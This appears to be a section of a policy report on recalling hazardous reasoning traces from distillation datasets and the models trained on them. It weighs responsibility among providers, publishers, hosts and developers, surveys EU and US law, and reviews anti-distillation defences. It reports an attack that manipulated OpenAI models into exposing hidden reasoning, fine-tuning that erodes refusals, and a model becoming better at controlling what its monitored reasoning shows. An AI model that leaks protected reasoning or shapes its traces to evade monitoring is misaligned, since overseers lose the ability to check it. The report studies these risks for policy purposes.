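The publisher now has to warn others without spreading the text. Quoting the row in a public notice would republish it, and giving its position would lead readers to it in old copies. Sending a hash privately to the publishers of related datasets lets them search their own files without receiving the row. They need separate hashes for the question, the trace and the whole row, because dataset builders reuse different parts.

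Five other datasets contain something from Dataset A:

| Dataset | What its builder did | How to find the affected row |
|---|---|---|
| B | Copied A whole and credited it | Follow the lineage record, then match the whole row by hash |
| C | Merged A and B | Match by hash and expect two copies |
| D | Kept A's questions and had a new teacher write the traces | Match the question by hash, then assess the new trace |
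| E | Reworded A's questions and traces | Search for similar text, then have a person check the matches |
| F | Copied A without credit | Search F's contents, because no record leads to it |

Dataset D may not need correction if the new teacher refused. The publisher of Dataset E cannot use a hash alone to search for similar text, so someone trusted with the original row has to run that search.

The next task is to find the models trained on these datasets. If their developers disclosed training data at the rate found across the Hub, they would name any dataset for only about 71 of every 1,000 models. For the rest, investigators would have to ask the developers or rely on indirect evidence.

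Even a developer who names Dataset C may not have trained on the bad row. The fine-tuned Qwen model described above trained for 150 steps on 18 examples at a time, which is 2,700 examples out of 21,490. If Dataset C were the same size and a developer used it in the same way, each copy of the row would have a 12.6% chance of being used. With two copies, the chance of training on at least one would be about 24%. Only a log of the rows used in training, or the settings needed to recreate their order, would show whether the bad row was among them.

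Suppose investigators confirm from the log that Model 1 was trained on the row. Another developer has fine-tuned Model 1 to make Model 2, which starts from the affected parameters. A third has trained Model 3 on traces that Model 1 generated. Model 3 was never trained on the original row, so it would be affected only if Model 1 had learned the content and reproduced it in those traces. The investigators can look for Model 2 by checking its declared parent or comparing its parameters with Model 1's, but for Model 3 they would have to audit the training data.

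Deleting the row from every dataset changes none of these models. The most reliable remedy is to return to a version of Model 1 saved before it saw the row and repeat the later training with corrected data. The developer needs that version, the rest of the training data and the original settings. If the training produced a separate adapter, discarding it and training a new one takes much less computation. Training the finished model to suppress the content is less reliable, since O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless text could undo one such safeguard.

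Comparing the old and retrained versions could help show whether the row made a difference. The developer can replace the version on its own page but cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

Similarly, in 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance forced the removal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, on copyright grounds. By then, according to Jewitt and colleagues, developers had used it to train models including Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT.

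## Who bears responsibility

In the worked recall, the publisher could delete the bad row, but only the developer of Model 1 could retrain the model. Responsibility for hazardous trace data is divided in a similar way among five parties:

- the teacher's provider, such as Alibaba for QwQ-32B
- the dataset's publisher, such as Solstice-AI, which merged the datasets in Project Solace
- the hosting site, such as Hugging Face
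- the student's developer, who trains a model on the dataset
- whoever releases the student's parameters or deploys it as a service

One organisation can have several of these roles. The OpenThoughts team, for example, published a dataset, trained a student model on it and released the model. Anyone who uses a model to hurt people is responsible for that act, but the five parties can make such acts easier or harder.

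### How the parties compare

| Party | Contribution to the harm | Knowledge | Power to prevent it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's provider | Its model wrote the traces | Knows the teacher well, but rarely knows who trains on its output | Can train the teacher to keep dangerous details out of traces; can limit access only if the model is closed | Income or wider use, unless students become competitors |
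| Dataset's publisher | Chose the rows and made them easy to get | Could read any row, but usually reads few | Can remove rows before the first download, but not afterwards from other people's copies | Reputation, seldom money |
| Hosting site | Distributes the file | Usually learns about a bad row only from a report | Can remove files and search its own site for copies | Users and paying customers |
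| Student's developer | Turns the text into a model's abilities and habits | Can test the student, but may know little about the data | Can change the data, add safety examples or cancel the release | A better model at low cost |
| Releaser or deployer | Gives people access to the student | A deployer can see how people use it; a releaser of parameters cannot | A deployer can ban users or withdraw the service; a releaser cannot retrieve copies | Income or reputation |

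The argument for giving the teacher model's provider the main responsibility is that a single improvement would reach every dataset later made with that model. If the teacher stops working through dangerous details before it refuses, nobody downstream has to find them. But training on even correct algebra can weaken a student model's refusals, and the teacher's provider cannot prevent that. An open-weight provider also has no control over the model after its release, and a closed model's outputs may have been collected by customers who broke the provider's terms. A heavy responsibility would give providers another reason to hide reasoning from everyone.

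Publishers are the last people who can delete a row before others copy it. They also decide which subjects to include, often without review by anyone else. However, many are volunteers with no training in chemistry or security. Strict liability would probably deter careful publishers first, since they use their own names and document their sources, while careless ones could upload anonymously.

It is reasonable to expect a host to act on reports of hazardous rows and look for exact copies, because it can compare a known row with files from many publishers. Expecting it to find every hazardous row unprompted is less reasonable, because most of a detector's flags would be false alarms.

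The developer of a student model decides whether to train it, benefits most from the training and can measure the result. But a refusal test would miss tendencies like those Tang and Yen's student models acquired, and a small developer may have no better information about a dataset than its description on the Hub.

Those who release or deploy the student model are the last to act. Nobody outside the developer can misuse the model before then, so a check at this stage can catch mistakes made at any earlier one. However, a company that deploys someone else's model may know nothing about its training data, because few model pages name any. Releasing a model's parameters calls for more caution than running it as a service, because the release cannot be undone.

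### A volunteer and a company

Suppose a volunteer merges twenty public trace datasets into a file of a million rows. One of the twenty contains 40 hazardous traces. The volunteer removes exact duplicates, reads a few hundred rows and keeps a column listing each row's source. A company then fine-tunes a model on the file, sells access to it as a coding assistant and later releases its parameters.

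The volunteer would struggle to find the 40 traces. At the error rates of YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the guard model discussed earlier, a scan would wrongly flag about 158,000 rows. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 2,600 hours. A duty to guarantee clean data would therefore stop most volunteers from merging datasets. It is reasonable to ask the volunteer to keep the source column, pass on the licences, state which checks they ran, and delete a bad row when someone reports it.

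The company can test its model on a few hundred harmful requests before and after training, as the OpenThoughts team did. This could reveal weakened refusals even if the volunteer had removed all 40 traces. The company can also add safety examples, and it earns money from the result. It should therefore bear the main responsibility for the student model's behaviour.

Responsibility is less clear if the student model has memorised a procedure from one of the 40 traces. The company's tests might never elicit it, and the volunteer did not know it was there. The volunteer would be more to blame if a source had been openly described as containing harmful content, and the company would be more to blame if it had ignored a warning about the row.

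### Hazard, copyright and contract

Most legal rules that affect trace data cover matters such as copyright and contract, not how dangerous the content is. As with the licence checks described earlier, these rules may permit a hazardous trace yet prohibit a harmless one that breaches a provider's terms or reproduces a copyrighted textbook.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) write in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* that all major language-model companies now treat distillation to train competing models as a violation of their terms. A customer who collects Claude's outputs for this purpose therefore violates Anthropic's terms. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who downloads those outputs from the Hub may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

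Copyright may not help the provider much either. The US Copyright Office holds that text generated entirely by a machine has no human author and therefore no copyright. Some providers do not object to distillation, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties in this area on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required them to:

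- publish a summary of the content they used for training
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model

Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

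The Commission's template for the summary covers public datasets and synthetic data, including text from other AI models. A completed summary could therefore show that a student model was trained on the output of a particular teacher model. But the summary is mainly for people with legal interests in the data, such as copyright holders. Providers need to name only the larger public datasets and do not have to report hazardous rows.

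A provider that releases a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties, but it must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty about hazardous training data. A voluntary 2025 code of practice lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure.

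Most people who fine-tune a model on traces fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, their duties for an ordinary model cover only the modification.

For example, Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a third of that compute would correspond to about 6 trillion tokens. OpenThoughts3 has about 14 billion tokens at the average length given earlier, so five passes through it would take 70 billion, or 0.4% of the original training. The OpenThinker3-7B results show that a modification of this size can greatly weaken refusals, so the compute threshold is a poor measure of the effect on safety.

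The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models place no duties on someone who only publishes a dataset. Its recitals encourage people who share open-source components to document them, for instance with data sheets.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 covers more of the people who fine-tune models. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians, whether free or paid, to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The requirement also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning that materially changes its performance.

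The company in the example would have to disclose information such as the sources or owners of its datasets, their approximate size, any cleaning it did, and whether it used synthetic data. It would also have to say whether the data included personal information or copyrighted material. The law does not require a search for hazardous content, and the volunteer, who has published data but no AI system, would have no duty under it.

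These disclosures could still help with a recall by revealing which developers used an affected dataset. Their value would depend on how specific the summaries are. A summary that lists only "publicly available reasoning data" would be nearly useless, but one that gives a dataset's name and version would let an investigator start searching.

### Rules for hosts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads if the host does not know about it, or acts quickly once it does. Hosts must let people report illegal content, but EU countries cannot require them to monitor everything they store. Whether hazardous text is illegal depends on other EU or national laws, not on the Act itself.

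The EU regulation on terrorist content online covers instructions for making or using weapons, explosives or hazardous substances for terrorist purposes. A host must remove such content within one hour of an official order. Material published for education, journalism, art or research is exempt, so whether the regulation covers an upload depends on its purpose as well as its wording.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It also protects users who repost other people's content, so it might protect a volunteer who only merges datasets. It does not protect a person who helped create the content, and courts have not settled how it applies to text generated with a language model.

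Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges. It is a federal crime to distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime, or to give them to someone knowing that the recipient plans such a crime. A volunteer who unknowingly included a hazardous trace would have neither the intent nor the knowledge that this crime requires.

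US copyright law protects hosts from liability if they remove infringing files after receiving a valid notice and meet certain other conditions. A rights holder therefore has an established procedure for getting a dataset removed, as the Books3 case showed. But someone who reports a dangerous but lawful chemistry trace has to rely on the host's own rules.

Hugging Face's content rules prohibit unlawful material, malicious code and uploads that violate other people's rights. Users can report a dataset, and the company can restrict or remove it. Publishers can also require people to request access before downloading a file, which suits datasets that researchers need but that should not circulate freely. The Hub automatically scans uploads for malware and exposed access keys, but the scans are not designed to recognise a hazardous procedure written in ordinary prose.

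The company sometimes restricts material that may be legal. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a well-publicised model trained on toxic posts from an internet forum. A few hazardous traces inside a large mathematics dataset would be much less visible, so the company would probably depend on someone finding and reporting them.

### US measures against distillation

The main US initiatives on distillation concern foreign competition rather than the contents of public datasets. According to CNAS, the White House found in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil US models. It also described planned steps to help companies defend themselves and hold those entities accountable.

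A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised extraction by foreign "entities of concern". At the end of October, Sen and colleagues wrote that policymakers were still working towards stricter regulation.

CNAS limits its definition of adversarial distillation to unauthorised access that helps a foreign adversary or an entity under its control. An American volunteer who uploaded a few thousand Claude traces for domestic hobbyists would not clearly meet that definition, and neither would a lawful dataset from QwQ-32B, whatever its contents.

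### OpenAI's July campaign

Providers have acted ahead of legislation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a coordinated distillation campaign that tried to obtain the reasoning OpenAI hides from users. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the activity began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation on 28 July, by which time the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

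OpenAI says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in a form the operators could see. They did not break into OpenAI's systems or read stored conversations. The company banned accounts, fixed the flaw, tightened its sign-up controls and shared information with other developers.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution, which is therefore less well supported than the dates and numbers. OpenAI called the activity a breach of its terms, which is a contractual complaint.

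### What the new defences achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%.

许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that Anthropic's main measures are limiting which accounts and models can access stored reasoning, using classifiers to block extraction attempts, and restricting accounts that keep trying. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

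OpenAI's figures, in webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), are success rates from its own automated tests:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic estimated how much text real distillers obtained, while OpenAI measured how often simulated attacks worked. Any extraction Anthropic missed would make the fall look larger than it was. OpenAI's measurement gives little information about how many people attack the service or what they try.

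A low success rate can still matter if there are many attempts. If each of the 16,000 prompts in July had been a separate attempt on current reasoning, the original rate would have given about 3,660 successes and the new rate about 144. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only about 1,000 traces. At the new rate, collecting that many traces would take about 111,000 attempts, which a large campaign might manage but a hobbyist would find difficult.

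Removing 90% of the harvested data also does not remove 90% of its value. In their economic model, Sen and colleagues assume that a student trained on *n* tokens reaches the quality

*g*(*n*) = *q*ₘₐₓ − *k*/*n*ᵗ,

where *q*ₘₐₓ is the best quality it could reach, *k* measures training efficiency and *t* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With a tenth of the tokens, the student's shortfall from *q*ₘₐₓ is 10ᵗ times as large. That is about 1.3 times if *t* is 0.1 and 3.2 times if *t* is 0.5. These values of *t* are only illustrations, but the loss to a distiller could be modest if the original collection was very large.

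Some researchers have tried to alter visible traces so that student models learn less from them. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied one such defence, antidistillation sampling, in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* In its original test setting, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but also reduced the teacher's by 20%. Whether it counted as effective depended on what the researchers assumed an attacker could do. They warn that a defence with vague assumptions can create a false sense of security, especially if a company uses it to justify regulatory compliance. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that seem effective right after distillation fail once the student receives further training.

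Even a perfect defence for closed models would not affect existing public datasets or new traces from open-weight teachers. It might also encourage more reconstructed traces like those described in the previous section, whose true author is harder to identify.

### Costs to users and to oversight

Users pay for reasoning that they cannot fully read. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that developers need to read it to find out why an automated process went wrong. O'Shei accepts that traces are not always reliable but says they are often the first sign of trouble and could let someone stop an agent before it does something destructive. A summary may be enough if it includes the problem, but the user cannot check what it leaves out.

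The defences can also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI's service now discards later reasoning if a developer edits an earlier message. Anthropic prevents newer accounts from editing Claude's earlier context, and 许 reports that this has forced some developers to update their software. Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but since 24 September 2026 the company has charged for requests that it blocks, so some users pay for legitimate requests that were blocked by mistake.

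Altering traces more directly harms users who can still see them. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling could garble the reasoning, for instance by switching to another language after a question in English.

Users at least notice when a request fails or a trace changes language, but other measures are less visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to Anthropic's statement that it would quietly make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its safeguards against distillation attempts were separate and visible to users. An affected researcher might blame their own method for a poor result that the provider had caused.

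A provider that withholds traces from users can still monitor the traces itself. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that monitoring reasoning may reveal more than monitoring actions and answers alone. But OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which gives outsiders more reason to want an independent check. Without access to the traces, they must rely largely on the provider's own account. This lack of access already hampers research, as the study mentioned earlier excluded closed models because their thinking text was unavailable.

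Hiding reasoning traces also has a direct safety benefit. If a model works through dangerous details and then refuses, the user can't see those details or publish them in a dataset. A provider could keep this benefit and limit the loss of oversight by letting vetted auditors read the full traces under confidentiality rules.

### Safety and commercial interest

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that distillation can spread advanced capabilities without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's October report says the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. OpenAI's training comparison gives some evidence that models gain cyber skill from training on exact traces.

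The same traces are commercially valuable. According to 许, Anthropic found that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a widely used programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Programming is one of the main uses that customers pay for, so a company that cared only about profit would also want to prevent such training.

Critics such as Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, argue that providers cite safety and intellectual property to justify secrecy, but "the moat is the point". Wang also finds it ironic that companies whose models learned from human knowledge forbid others to learn from those models. Wang has a commercial interest in the dispute, having offered a service that generates substitute traces. The argument shows that providers gain from secrecy, but not that their safety concern is false.

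Anthropic says its defences have cost it "meaningful revenue" from trillions of tokens that distillers would have paid for. It argues that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. But CNAS thinks US developers have strong incentives to act, because helping a competitor costs them more than they earn from the sales. Both could be right at different times, since the sales bring in money immediately, while the competing model arrives later and may hurt every provider, including those that paid for defences.

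In Sen and colleagues' economic model, the incumbent company earns money when a competitor buys its outputs for distillation, then loses customers to the cheaper AI model that results. If distillation can be detected reliably, a large enough penalty always deters it, but the incumbent can then charge monopoly prices, which leaves users worse off. The incumbent could instead distil its own AI model and sell the smaller version cheaply, which would preserve some of the benefit to users. The economic model has only two companies and does not include harm from misuse, so it cannot show whether a penalty would be worthwhile overall.

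### Proposals for closing the gaps

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading developers of closed models, wants shared norms that discourage adversarial distillation without obstructing authorised uses. It acknowledges that every method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. Anthropic wants other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model.

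CNAS draws attention to cloud companies, which sell access to several developers' models and can see suspicious activity that the developers cannot. But these companies have promised their customers privacy. Amazon, for example, guarantees that it does not share users' inputs or the models' outputs with the model providers. A rule requiring such sharing could expose campaigns spread across several services but weaken ordinary customers' confidentiality.

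CNAS also calls for controlled experiments on how much distillation improves a student model. It notes that testing this directly for the Chinese companies would mean training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments with small models and public trace datasets would cost far less. They could also measure the students' hazardous knowledge and refusals, which matter more than general abilities for deciding who should check a dataset.

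These proposals mainly protect closed models from people who copy them. They would do little about a lawful dataset with hazardous rows, or about a student model that refuses less after training on harmless rows. A more useful rule for those cases would require developers to test a student model's safety before release, whatever its training compute, and to name the exact datasets and versions they used. Hosts could support this rule by letting people report hazardous rows confidentially and giving those reports the same priority as copyright notices.
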